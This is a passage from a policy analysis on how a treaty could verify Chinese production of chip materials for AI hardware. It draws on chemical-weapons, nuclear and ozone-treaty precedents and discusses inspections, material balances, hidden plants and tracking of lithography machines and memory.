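| Wet chemicals | 20–60 |
| Deposition materials | 15–40 |
| Slurries and pads | 8–20 |
| Total | About 110–300 |

The range for photoresists starts from six companies: Nata, Dinglong, Xuzhou B&C, Kehua, Sinyang and Hengkun. The range for masks starts from HK01's count of more than 15 independent mask shops. The range for gases is the least certain, because many companies refill or repurify gas that others made, and a treaty would have to specify whether each of them counts.

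Purified ingredients are harder still to count. A rough estimate is

ingredient plants = finished-product plants × domestic ingredient suppliers for each ÷ customers of each supplier.

If 110 finished-product plants have two suppliers each, and each supplier serves two of those plants, there are 110 suppliers. With 300 plants, five suppliers for each and still two customers per supplier, there are 750. These estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two, because companies rarely publish their suppliers.

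Even 1,000 plants would be fewer than China already declares under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025), China's industry ministry has a system for collecting the data and issued new rules for those reports in February 2025. India's National Authority put the country's declarations for 2024 at 679 facilities, and the UK authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). The paperwork for a chip treaty would be manageable, although each entry would need to be much more detailed than most of those reports.

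A treaty could also start with ArF photoresist, its resins and its photoacid generators, which might involve only 10 to 35 sites. If plants declared both the ingredients and the finished product, inspectors could check one against the other. For example, if resin makes up 5 percent of photoresist and resin makers reported selling 10.5 tonnes, the mixing plants should have made 210 tonnes of photoresist. If the mixing plants reported only 200 tonnes, inspectors would ask what happened to the other half tonne of resin.

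The comparison is less precise if recipes vary. At 4 percent resin, the same 10.5 tonnes of resin would make about 260 tonnes of photoresist, and at 6 percent only 175. To find a missing 10 tonnes of photoresist, inspectors would need the resin content of each product, which photoresist makers regard as a trade secret. A state could also falsify both sets of figures, though it would then have to keep more companies' accounts consistent.

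It therefore seems best for a treaty to require declarations covering finished products and a few specialised ingredients. Declarations of finished products alone would miss a secret mixing plant, but that plant would still need resin and photoacid generator, and declarations covering those ingredients could help reveal it.

### Iran's centrifuges and imports

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers shows how a treaty can monitor both domestic production and imports. Iran could build its own centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, so import controls alone couldn't show how many it had. The deal focused on two parts that Iran made domestically: rotor tubes, which spin, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of some rotors.

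For 20 years, Iran was to give the IAEA an inventory of its rotors and bellows, report every change and let inspectors count and number the parts. It also had to declare where it made the parts and which machines it used to make them. For 25 years, the IAEA was to monitor all uranium ore concentrate, the powder that uranium mills produce, whether Iran made it or bought it. Inspectors would follow the powder until it reached a declared plant for the next stage of processing.

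The deal covered a raw material and a finished part but didn't try to track everything in between. Almost any route to an enriched-uranium weapon would require both. Photoresist is harder to monitor than rotors because it is a liquid, and a small measurement error in every batch can add up to tonnes. A treaty could require numbered bottles, but inspectors would also have to check their contents.

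Iran's imports of listed nuclear and dual-use goods went through a separate procurement channel. A country whose company wanted to sell Iran these goods had to submit a proposal that named the end user and the purpose. A working group of the deal's members reviewed it, and the UN Security Council made the final decision. Buying a listed item outside the channel was a violation whatever Iran meant to do with it. If a chip treaty required approval for every import of photoresist, inspectors likewise wouldn't have to prove what an unapproved import was for.

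Both kinds of monitoring ended early. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the deal's nuclear limits the following year. In February 2021, about five years after the deal's extra monitoring measures took effect, Iran stopped carrying them out. It removed the IAEA's cameras in 2022. The agency later reported that it had lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows and ore concentrate. The procurement channel formally lasted until September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany brought back the earlier UN sanctions. Iran, Russia and China rejected that step as unlawful.

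The monitoring stopped because the political agreement collapsed, so its end is not evidence that the method couldn't work. But it shows that a gap in the records can matter for a long time. Nobody outside Iran could count the rotors it made after February 2021, and rotors can be stored for years. A similar gap would matter for less time with photoresist than with its dry ingredients, because photoresist spoils sooner.

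In exchange for sanctions relief, Iran also accepted duties that the other parties did not. China would be in a much stronger position to refuse a one-sided arrangement.

### Secrets, reciprocity and shared equipment

Chemical companies would object that declarations expose their trade secrets. The convention limits this partly by using broad ranges for many quantities, and companies in the UK can choose among four levels of confidentiality for their data. A chip treaty couldn't rely on broad ranges, because they would hide a 10-tonne diversion, but it could collect exact figures and restrict who sees them. Most declarations could leave out recipes. Inspectors could check the resin content of a particular photoresist at the plant without taking a copy of the formula.

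Beijing's more serious worry is that a list of the Chinese plants that supply 7-nanometre-class fabs, with their output and customers, would show Washington which companies to sanction. Krawec notes that the IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential, and a chip treaty body could do the same. But if American officials couldn't see the Chinese figures, they would have to trust the treaty body's staff to judge them. The parties might agree that each sees the other's national totals and any unexplained discrepancies, while only the staff see company names.

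Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declaring chemical plants therefore looks possible, although those governments weren't also trying to cut off each other's suppliers.

China would almost certainly demand that Japanese, American and South Korean plants make the same declarations. That is reasonable, because the United States could hide a fab too, and would have suppliers at home or in allied countries. Reciprocal declarations would also make it harder for China to divert photoresist through a fab in a third country. But Japanese companies would have to disclose what they sell to customers such as TSMC and Samsung.

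The administrative cost would be modest for these countries, since they already run offices that collect declarations for the convention. They would still need new legal powers, because the convention doesn't cover mixing plants or resins. They could enforce the duty as Britain does, by making it an offence for a company to fail to return its form without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information.

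Multipurpose plants are a more technical problem. The same reactor can make photoacid generator one month and a drug ingredient the next, and a mixing plant may supply both display factories and chip fabs. A treaty covering every plant that could make a listed product might have to include thousands of ordinary chemical sites, but if it covered only plants that reported making one, a state could make the product for a few weeks a year at a plant it hadn't declared.

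Schedule 2 declarations already state whether a plant is dedicated to a listed chemical or makes several products. A chip treaty could go further and require a declaration from any plant with a combination of equipment that suggests it makes chip materials, such as metal-free reactors, filters for particles a few nanometres across, and instruments that detect metals at parts per billion. Some drug and battery plants would have some of this equipment, but few would have all of it. The definition would need regular updates because a state could redesign its equipment to fall just outside it.

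### False and careless declarations

A state can easily lie in a declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but its declaration was incomplete. According to the OPCW report, Syria had amended it 20 times by the end of 2024, adding a production facility, four research facilities, six chemical warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. Of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised, 19 were still unresolved.

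The rest began to emerge only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reported that former Syrian chemical weapons experts gave information in interviews, and that inspectors then visited a military base in the Aleppo area in January 2026 to assess 75 undeclared cylinders and containers for ingredients. Inspectors under a treaty with China could not count on similar help.

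Syria's false declaration was still useful because it gave inspectors specific claims to test. When the evidence contradicted those claims, the Syrian government had to keep changing its account. Without a declaration, inspectors would have had to prove that a chemical was illegal before they could ask why it was there. Similarly, if inspectors found a photoresist plant missing from China's list, the omission would be a violation even if the plant supplied only legitimate fabs.

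Careless errors in declarations could hide deliberate ones. In 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were large enough to declare (70 percent) showed discrepancies. Many may have innocent causes, such as a cargo that left one country in December and reached another in January. In 2024, OPCW inspectors recommended adding information to declarations after 108 of their 200 industry inspections, and three more visits were to plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection. If records of photoresist were equally poor, a missing 10 tonnes would be one discrepancy among hundreds.

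Better records should reduce that problem. Annual reports for the convention add up a whole country's trade, whereas a chip treaty could require both buyers and sellers to report each delivery. Most mismatches would then involve a single, traceable shipment. But comparing records can't reveal photoresist that neither the plant nor the buyer reports, so the treaty body would need evidence from other sources.

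## Inspecting declared plants and finding undeclared ones

A treaty would have to provide for both inspecting declared plants and finding secret ones. Inspectors at a declared photoresist plant have specific figures to test, but they may not even know which province a secret plant is in. Inspecting the declared plants well helps only a little with finding the others.

### A visit to a declared plant

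The Chemical Weapons Convention's routine for inspecting Schedule 2 sites, which make or use chemicals with some industrial applications, is a good template. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before its inspectors reach such a site, and they may stay for up to 96 hours. Sites that make less sensitive chemicals get 120 hours' notice and a visit of up to 24 hours. A team usually has two to four inspectors, or as many as six if it will take samples. Government officials meet the team at the airport, check its equipment against an approved list and escort it throughout.

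At the plant, managers first brief the inspectors for up to three hours, because the declaration contains little about how the site works. The inspectors may tour the site before agreeing on a plan with the managers. They then examine the production areas, compare the declaration with the company's records and write up their findings. They lock and seal their workroom whenever they leave it.

Photoresist inspectors might want less warning, since someone with a van can remove a few hundred bottles in an afternoon. The Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that many states have signed with the IAEA, is a precedent. Baker notes that it lets inspectors do some checks at nuclear sites on two hours' notice.

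Most of the work would be comparing a plant's books with its meters and shipping records. A plant that makes 50 tonnes of photoresist a year fills about 12,500 four-litre bottles. Inspectors could pick 20 batches from the production log and check each one against the scale readings, the counter on the bottling machine, the delivery note and the fab's receipt. This would not reveal a batch that managers left out of the log. Inspectors would therefore also have to start from deliveries of resin, solvent and empty bottles and trace where everything went, since a plant hiding 10 tonnes of photoresist would also have to hide about 2,500 bottles.

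Sampling would show whether a plant labels its products correctly. A plant could, for example, record ArF photoresist as the cheaper KrF type and sell it to a hidden fab through a display company. Measuring how much 193-nanometre light the liquid absorbs would expose the false label. OPCW inspectors can set their instruments to report only matches with a library of listed chemicals, which keeps a company's other products private. But they don't sample often. Inspectors took and analysed samples on site in one of the seven inspections of Schedule 2 facilities in China in 2015, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*.

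Sealed instruments could monitor a plant between visits. A scale under each mixing vessel would record the total weight of every batch without revealing its ingredients, and inspectors would check the scale's seal and calibration on each visit. Baker suggested similar instruments for chipmaking machines, and monitoring everything that leaves a fab's perimeter. Inspectors would also compare the building with its floor plan to look for rooms they had never entered, since a second vessel there would have no scale.

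Companies would want to keep their formulas from inspectors. The convention allows "managed access", in which managers can cover labels, switch off screens or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. These measures protect recipes, but a manager could also use them to hide an undeclared product. In a challenge inspection, a state that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way. A chip treaty could extend that rule to routine visits. For instance, a plant that refused to show a vessel's recipe screen would have to let inspectors weigh the vessel and test a sample.

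### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors calculate how much material is missing from a plant's accounts over a set period. They call the result material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant's material balance works much like the national balance discussed earlier, except that inspectors can weigh the materials themselves. Krawec describes how the IAEA compares a state's declared stocks with the agency's own inspection data.

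Suppose a large plant makes photoresist for both chips and display panels. It starts the year with 60 tonnes of product and ingredients, receives 1,000 tonnes of ingredients, ships 985 tonnes of product and 10 tonnes of waste, and ends the year with 58. The material unaccounted for is

60 + 1,000 − 985 − 10 − 58 = 7 tonnes.

Seven tonnes of ArF photoresist would supply the larger hypothetical fab for about eight months. But if the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the plant's throughput, or 10 tonnes, it could easily produce a 7-tonne gap. With the alarm set at two standard deviations, as before, inspectors would investigate only gaps above 20 tonnes. A real diversion of 10 tonnes would trigger the alarm 16 percent of the time. The plant would have to divert about 36 tonnes before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing.

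The nuclear industry has the same problem with plutonium. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of it a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Material may also be missing without anyone having diverted it. In 1994, a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel had about 70 kilograms stuck as dust inside its equipment, and the operator had to clean the equipment to recover it. Photoresist also stays behind in filters and pipes, and workers flush it out with solvent that is hard to account for exactly.

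Inspectors can shrink the error by keeping a separate balance for each product. If the large plant makes only 50 tonnes of ArF photoresist, a 1 percent error in that balance is half a tonne, and the alarm level is 1 tonne. The larger fab could no longer get its 10 tonnes there unnoticed. But a fab starting 2,500 wafers a month could still get enough by taking half a tonne from each of five such plants. Inspectors might catch this by adding the five balances. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined alarm level would be about 2.2 tonnes, slightly less than the missing 2.5.

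As in the national balance, errors that always go in the same direction accumulate instead of averaging out. If a plant makes 100 batches of 10 tonnes a year, random weighing errors of 1 percent per batch add up to only about 1 tonne, but a scale that always reads 1 percent low leaves 10 tonnes unrecorded. Inspectors should therefore bring their own reference weights.

Separate balances don't help with bulk materials. The larger fab needs about 480 tonnes of polishing slurry a year, while a 1 percent error at a plant that makes 50,000 tonnes is 500 tonnes.

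### How many plants inspectors would reach

The earlier estimate of Chinese plants making finished chip materials ran from about 110 to 300. If there are 300 and inspectors visit 60 at random each year, a given plant has a 20 percent chance of a visit. Over three years the chance is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent.

Inspectors may also visit a cheating plant and miss the cheating. If they detect it half the time, the chance of catching it falls to 10 percent a year and 27 percent over three years. Spreading the cheating over more plants makes each diversion smaller but makes a visit to one of those plants more likely. With five plants involved, inspectors would have about a 67 percent chance of visiting at least one in a given year.

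Inspectors could make better use of 60 visits than by choosing sites at random. Perhaps 10 to 35 sites make ArF photoresist or its main ingredients, so inspectors could visit all of them every year and still have at least 25 visits for the rest. Those visits should remain unpredictable, or managers would know after each inspection that they wouldn't be inspected again for a year. The OPCW selects sites with an algorithm that weighs each site's risk and how recently it was inspected.

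Inspectors under the convention visit a much smaller share of plants. The inspection figures below come from OPCW (2025), and the shares are based on the numbers of declared facilities given earlier.

| Group | Declared facilities | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 42 | 9% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 10 |
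| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
| Total | 5,502 | 200 | 3.6% | 11 |

At that rate, inspectors would visit an ordinary chemical plant once every 34 years on average. They visit a larger share of the sites liable to inspection than the table suggests, because the threshold for inspection is often several times the threshold for declaration. For example, a Schedule 3 site must declare at 30 tonnes but becomes liable to inspection only above 200. The UK government reports that inspectors return to its Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average. If that is typical, they visit between a quarter and a third of liable Schedule 2 sites each year.

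The number of inspections has fallen from 241 in 2016, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was again 200, across 39 countries, and that 210 inspections are planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The director-general warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent inspectors from completing the 2026 plan.

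China is used to these visits, having received 710 inspections of all kinds by March 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Many were at sites where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the 500th industry inspection in China took place in 2024. There had been about 330 by the end of 2015, so inspectors have since visited roughly 19 industrial sites a year, a little over 1 percent of China's about 1,430 declared facilities.

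The low rate is partly deliberate, because the convention limits inspections of Schedule 3 and other chemical production sites to a combined 20 a year in any one country. Sixty visits a year to Chinese chip-material plants would be three times that limit. If each took as much work as a Schedule 2 inspection, they would need about 1,080 inspector days, or nearly half of what the OPCW used for industry inspections worldwide in 2024. The expense would be minor for two governments that wanted the treaty to work, but Beijing's consent to so many visits would be harder to get.

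### A right that nobody has used

The convention also lets a state demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice, and inspectors may work around the clock for up to 84 hours. According to the UK guide, which dates from 2023 or later, no state has ever requested one. The OPCW received no request in 2024, but trained its inspectors for one.

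Governments have reasons not to request challenge inspections. A request is a public accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious. The accuser may also have to explain how it came to suspect the site. The IAEA has been similarly reluctant to use its right to special inspections. Baker notes that it didn't carry one out after Israel bombed a building in Syria that news outlets suspected of housing a reactor.

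Challenge inspections are also slower than the 12 hours' notice suggests. The inspected state can wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives before letting inspectors through the perimeter, although its officials must start recording departing vehicles well before then. In that time, workers could take every bottle out of a small photoresist plant and flush the vessels, but removing the clean room, the pipes and the traces in the drains would be harder.

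A chip treaty could make inspections politically easier to request by giving each party a yearly quota of visits that it doesn't have to justify. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared nuclear sites. If a similar quota covered undeclared buildings, a request would no longer amount to an accusation. But China and the United States would each have to let the other choose buildings for inspectors to enter without giving a reason.

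### How small a hidden plant could be

Ten tonnes of photoresist a year is about 200 litres a week, which one 500-litre vessel could make with a batch every fortnight. The plant would also need filters, a clean bottling station, a cold store and a laboratory that can measure metals at parts per billion. The whole plant might fit into 500 square metres, about the size of a small supermarket, and employ 20 to 40 people. These are rough guesses, but even a plant several times larger would look like an ordinary workshop from above.

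A hidden plant would also need only small deliveries, about one 200-litre drum of solvent and 10 kilograms of resin a week. A pilot-scale reactor could produce that much resin, which comes to half a tonne a year. The plant would use too little power to stand out in an industrial district.

Testing is the hardest part to hide. Photoresist makers check their batches by exposing wafers on a suitable machine, and few companies have a spare ArF machine. The simplest solution for a state would be to mix the photoresist next to its hidden fab and test it there. It could also put the plant inside a declared chemical site, where solvent deliveries and safety equipment would not look unusual. Inspectors should therefore look first at unexplained rooms on sites they already visit, and at sales of the special filters and laboratory instruments.

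*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, customs data, financial records and insiders among the ways to find secret AI facilities. A fab is much easier to find by satellite than a photoresist plant.

Insiders look more promising. Suppose each of 30 employees has a 1 percent chance a year of reporting the plant, independently of the others. Somebody reports it within five years with a probability of

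1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78 percent.

A state would choose loyal staff and watch them, so the real chance that they would report a violation could be far lower. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined government could stop employees from contacting a treaty body, and suggest regular in-person interviews. Inspectors could interview chemists at declared plants, who may know of colleagues who left for jobs they can't discuss. But a chemist in China who helped foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk.

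### Iraq

Before 1991, Iraq had an inspection agreement with the IAEA that covered its declared nuclear material. Inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found the material where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't visit. Iraq also built much of the equipment itself, for an enrichment method from the 1940s that foreign export officials weren't watching closely.

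After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. Defectors and foreign intelligence helped them uncover its nuclear programme. Baker argues that Iraq's near success led governments to strengthen nuclear inspections. He also finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from an inspected facility, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. That suggests inspections deter cheating at declared plants. A state that still wants to cheat has to use undeclared sites, as Iraq did.

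UN inspectors used import records to uncover another Iraqi programme without first having to find its factory. They learned from suppliers that in 1988 Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could use. Iraqi officials couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of it, and in July 1995 they admitted that Iraq had produced biological weapons agents.

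In March 1996, the Security Council made monitoring of Iraq's imports systematic with Resolution 1051. Governments had to report planned sales to Iraq of listed goods with possible weapons uses, and Iraq had to report the same purchases. Inspectors could then check that the goods were where Iraq said they were. The arrangement worked as intended for less than three years because inspectors left Iraq in December 1998.

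Iraq bought growth medium abroad, so inspectors had a quantity to ask about. But the enrichment equipment it made at home left far fewer foreign sales to trace. A hidden Chinese fab that bought only domestic photoresist would have the same advantage, and could draw on a much larger chemical industry.

### CFC-11 in eastern China

Scientists found another violation without entering the country. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing it by 2010, so its concentration in the air should then have fallen steadily. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012, which implied that somebody was making the gas again.

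*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park, Saito and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The study combined weather models with measurements from the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the wind sometimes brings air from the Chinese mainland, to estimate where the gas came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

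Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had talked to Chinese foam companies, several of which admitted using CFC-11. Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement. Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that emissions from the region had returned to their pre-2013 level by 2019.

The method worked because CFC-11 leaks from factories and foam, lasts about 50 years in the air and has no natural source. New production was also illegal everywhere, so scientists didn't have to separate a secret factory's emissions from those of legal ones, though they did have to allow for gas escaping from old refrigerators and buildings. They didn't need Beijing's permission because the instruments were in other countries.

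Even so, it took more than five years from the start of the extra emissions to trace them to particular provinces. The measurements didn't identify any individual factories, so people on the ground had to find them.

No chemical in photoresist leaves a comparable trace in the air. The resin doesn't evaporate. The solvent does, but it breaks down within days, and paint makers release far more of it. The quantities are also far too small to detect this way, since a hidden plant's entire output of 10 tonnes is one three-hundredth of the uncertainty in the CFC-11 estimate.

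Testing water is a little more promising. Many photoacid generators for ArF photoresist contain a fluorinated fragment that persists for decades, and chemists have found such fragments in wastewater from fabs. But the larger fab uses only about 50 kilograms of photoacid generator a year, and other Chinese factories release similar compounds. A sample from a suspected building's drain could support other evidence, but testing rivers across China would not find the building. The long-lived fluorinated gases that fabs use to etch wafers and clean machines are the closest parallel to CFC-11. However, detecting them would help locate the fab rather than the photoresist plant, and declared fabs release them legally.

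### With Chinese cooperation and without it

If China cooperated fully, inspectors could visit every ArF photoresist site each year, keep sealed scales on the vessels and match deliveries with fabs' receipts. Within a year or two they could establish, to within about a tonne, that each declared ArF line was sending its output to declared fabs. They could never prove that no other plant existed, but their confidence would grow with every unexplained room they were allowed to enter and every document that was consistent with the rest. Similarly, the IAEA relaxes routine inspections only after it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear facilities.

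Syria shows how slow the work can be even when a government helps. Its new government pledged full cooperation in 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and has since handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. The OPCW has over 100 possible sites to check and visited 20 of them in the year to March 2026. When inspectors reached the base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine the 75 undeclared cylinders, the cylinders were gone. The OPCW had asked for them to stay in place, but Syrian officials said that somebody had removed them a month earlier and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

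China might instead allow visits to declared plants but resist visits anywhere else. Inspectors could then confirm the declared plants' figures, which would force anyone cheating to build a separate supply chain. But inspectors could learn little about whether one existed. If China closed its declared plants as well, other governments would have only foreign sales records, satellites and spies, and would have to decide how suspicious the refusal itself was.

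Intelligence agencies have played the largest part in finding undeclared nuclear sites. Baker reviewed the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigation began. In Iraq, the IAEA was using special powers it received after the Gulf War. Baker found that the IAEA's ordinary procedures were not the main reason for the investigation in any of the four states.

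Four states are a small sample, and the sample can't include secret facilities that nobody found. The sites were also reactors and enrichment plants, which are much easier to notice than a room for mixing photoresist. Tips can also be wrong. In 2002 and 2003, UN inspectors followed up foreign intelligence about Iraqi sites and found no active weapons programme.

Inspections make tips more useful because inspectors can check whether a tip is right. Suppose a hidden plant could be in any of 10,000 buildings and inspectors can enter 20 a year. If they choose at random, they have a 0.2 percent chance of entering the right one in a given year. If an intelligence agency gives them a list of 20 buildings that is 50 percent likely to include the plant, their chance rises to 50 percent. Inspectors can also check a government's explanation against records held abroad. Syria told the IAEA that some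 suspicious material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

A tip helps less if the state can keep inspectors out. In 1992, IAEA samples from a declared North Korean plant indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that might hold the waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors never established how much plutonium it had made.

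## What a treaty could track besides materials

A workshop that mixes photoresist is easy to hide, but the fab it supplies also needs lithography machines, spare parts and a lot of electricity. The finished processors need memory and data centers to run in. If inspectors could no longer track materials through imports, they could look for any of these instead. But China is learning to make some of them too, so part of this evidence would disappear along with the import records.

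### Lithography machines

The larger hypothetical fab starts 10,000 wafers a month and exposes each one 40 times with ArF light, or 400,000 exposures a month. If a machine can expose 4,000 wafers a day, the fab needs four machines. A fab starting 1,000 wafers a month needs one.

Lithography machines are much easier to count than litres of photoresist. An immersion machine costs tens of millions of dollars and has a serial number, and the maker's engineers normally install it. ASML had 98.7 percent of the immersion market, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), so a treaty body could compile most of its register from one company's records. Fabs also use these machines to make memory and 28-nanometre chips, so a sale would not be suspicious by itself, and inspectors would look instead for machines that had left their registered address.

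This evidence is beginning to weaken. In July 2026, a person familiar with the programme told Reuters that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The five planned for 2026 are probably the ones that Chinese fabs have since been testing for 28-nanometre production.

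"Mass production" is an overstatement. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) calls the step a move towards "limited commercial deployment", and Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Some critical components still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers are holding back output, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, which relays a report by The Information. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), some of whose engineers joined Aishengna, claimed in November that over 90 percent of the key components in its wafer-patterning machines were domestic. That claim may not apply to immersion machines.

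A month before the July news, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, predicted that China would reach commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. Five unproven machines don't refute that forecast, but a secret programme doesn't need commercial scale. If Aishengna's machines work half as fast as ASML's, the larger fab needs seven of them. The 20 planned for 2027 could then equip almost three such fabs, provided they are precise enough for 7-nanometre-class chips.

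Until then, a treaty could track the Japanese components, much as it could track imported resin after China learned to mix photoresist. Tracking imports of other machines would reveal less because Chinese companies already sell etching and deposition equipment to advanced fabs. Foreign companies still dominate the market for machines that find defects on wafers, however.

### Spare parts and service

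A fab can buy its machines before a treaty begins, but it can't run them for long without replacement parts. The chamber of an ArF laser wears out, for example. Suppose the laser fires 75,000 pulses to expose a wafer and a chamber lasts 50 billion pulses. The larger fab makes 4.8 million exposures a year, so it needs

4,800,000 × 75,000 ÷ 50 billion ≈ 7 chambers a year.

ASML's American subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton supply most of these lasers. The chambers have few uses besides lithography, so an order from an unknown address is informative. But a state could store 20 chambers in one room, or strip them from old machines, as the builders of the EUV prototype did with other parts. China also has its own lithography laser maker, RSLaser in Beijing.

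Service visits could provide better evidence than parts, because an engineer who repairs a machine sees where it is and how heavily the fab has used it. A treaty could require ASML to report both. American politicians now treat servicing mainly as a loophole. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that gaps in servicing rules let Chinese fabs maintain restricted machines. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from servicing machines at SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers. The ban might slow those fabs, but ASML's engineers would no longer see the machines, and Chinese companies would have a strong reason to learn to repair them.

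### The fab itself

A fab needs a large clean room, gas tanks, cooling equipment and exhaust scrubbers. The satellites Baker suggested using could photograph most of these, even if Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones.

China builds so many fabs that a secret advanced one would be hard to identify. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is building fabs as well. Most Chinese fabs make older chips, and from above they look much like an advanced one. A state could therefore build an advanced fab openly and declare it as a plant for car or display chips. Inspectors would have to go inside and check which machines it had.

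Electricity use has the same weakness. If each wafer takes 1,500 kilowatt-hours, a plausible figure for this class of chip, the larger fab draws about 20 megawatts continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that even a steady load of 10 megawatts blends in with those of smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. A fab starting 1,000 wafers a month would draw only 2 megawatts. The treaty body would also need records from Chinese power companies, which Beijing could withhold or alter.

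Water use is no more distinctive. At 8 cubic metres a wafer, the larger fab would use about 2,600 cubic metres a day, as much as a town of 15,000 to 20,000 people, and recycling could cut that considerably. The fab's exhaust is more distinctive because it contains long-lived fluorinated gases such as carbon tetrafluoride. If 10 grams per wafer escaped the scrubbers, the fab would emit 1.2 tonnes a year. But aluminium smelters also release carbon tetrafluoride, and China emits thousands of tonnes of it a year. An instrument next to a suspected building might detect the fab's emissions, but a monitoring station in Korea or Japan would not.

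These signs are therefore more useful for checking a tip than for searching the country. If a building declared as a warehouse draws 20 megawatts and has scrubbers on its roof, another party has good grounds to demand an inspection.

### Memory and packaging

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes tracking the later stages of chipmaking. In notes on a draft treaty, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, its researchers suggest starting with the production of high-bandwidth memory and processors, then following the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. The only input to chip production they name is the EUV machine. They argue that the supply chain is so narrow that it would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate".

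The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. Parties could generally expect approval to sell each other chips, which stay useful for only a few years, but not chipmaking machines. Otherwise, according to the notes, a country could join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. If monitoring production proved infeasible, the institute would fall back on banning new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to check that fabs had closed or were making something else.

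The argument based on a narrow supply chain applies better to Nvidia and TSMC than to Huawei, which designs its own AI processors, or SMIC, which doesn't need EUV. Memory looks like the best stage to monitor among those listed in the notes.

An AI processor with six stacks of eight memory chips each needs 48 memory chips, so a million processors need 48 million. If a wafer yields 350 memory chips that survive both production and stacking, making that many takes about 137,000 wafers, roughly four times the 33,000 needed for the processors themselves. Few products other than AI processors use this kind of memory.

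SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. China's CXMT is trying to join them and is due to receive some of the first domestic immersion lithography machines. CXMT already processes more than 200,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month, so once it can make high-bandwidth memory, diverting less than 6 percent of its wafers would supply enough for a million processors a year. Memory also lasts for years in storage. Designers could use slower memory instead, but each processor would do less work.

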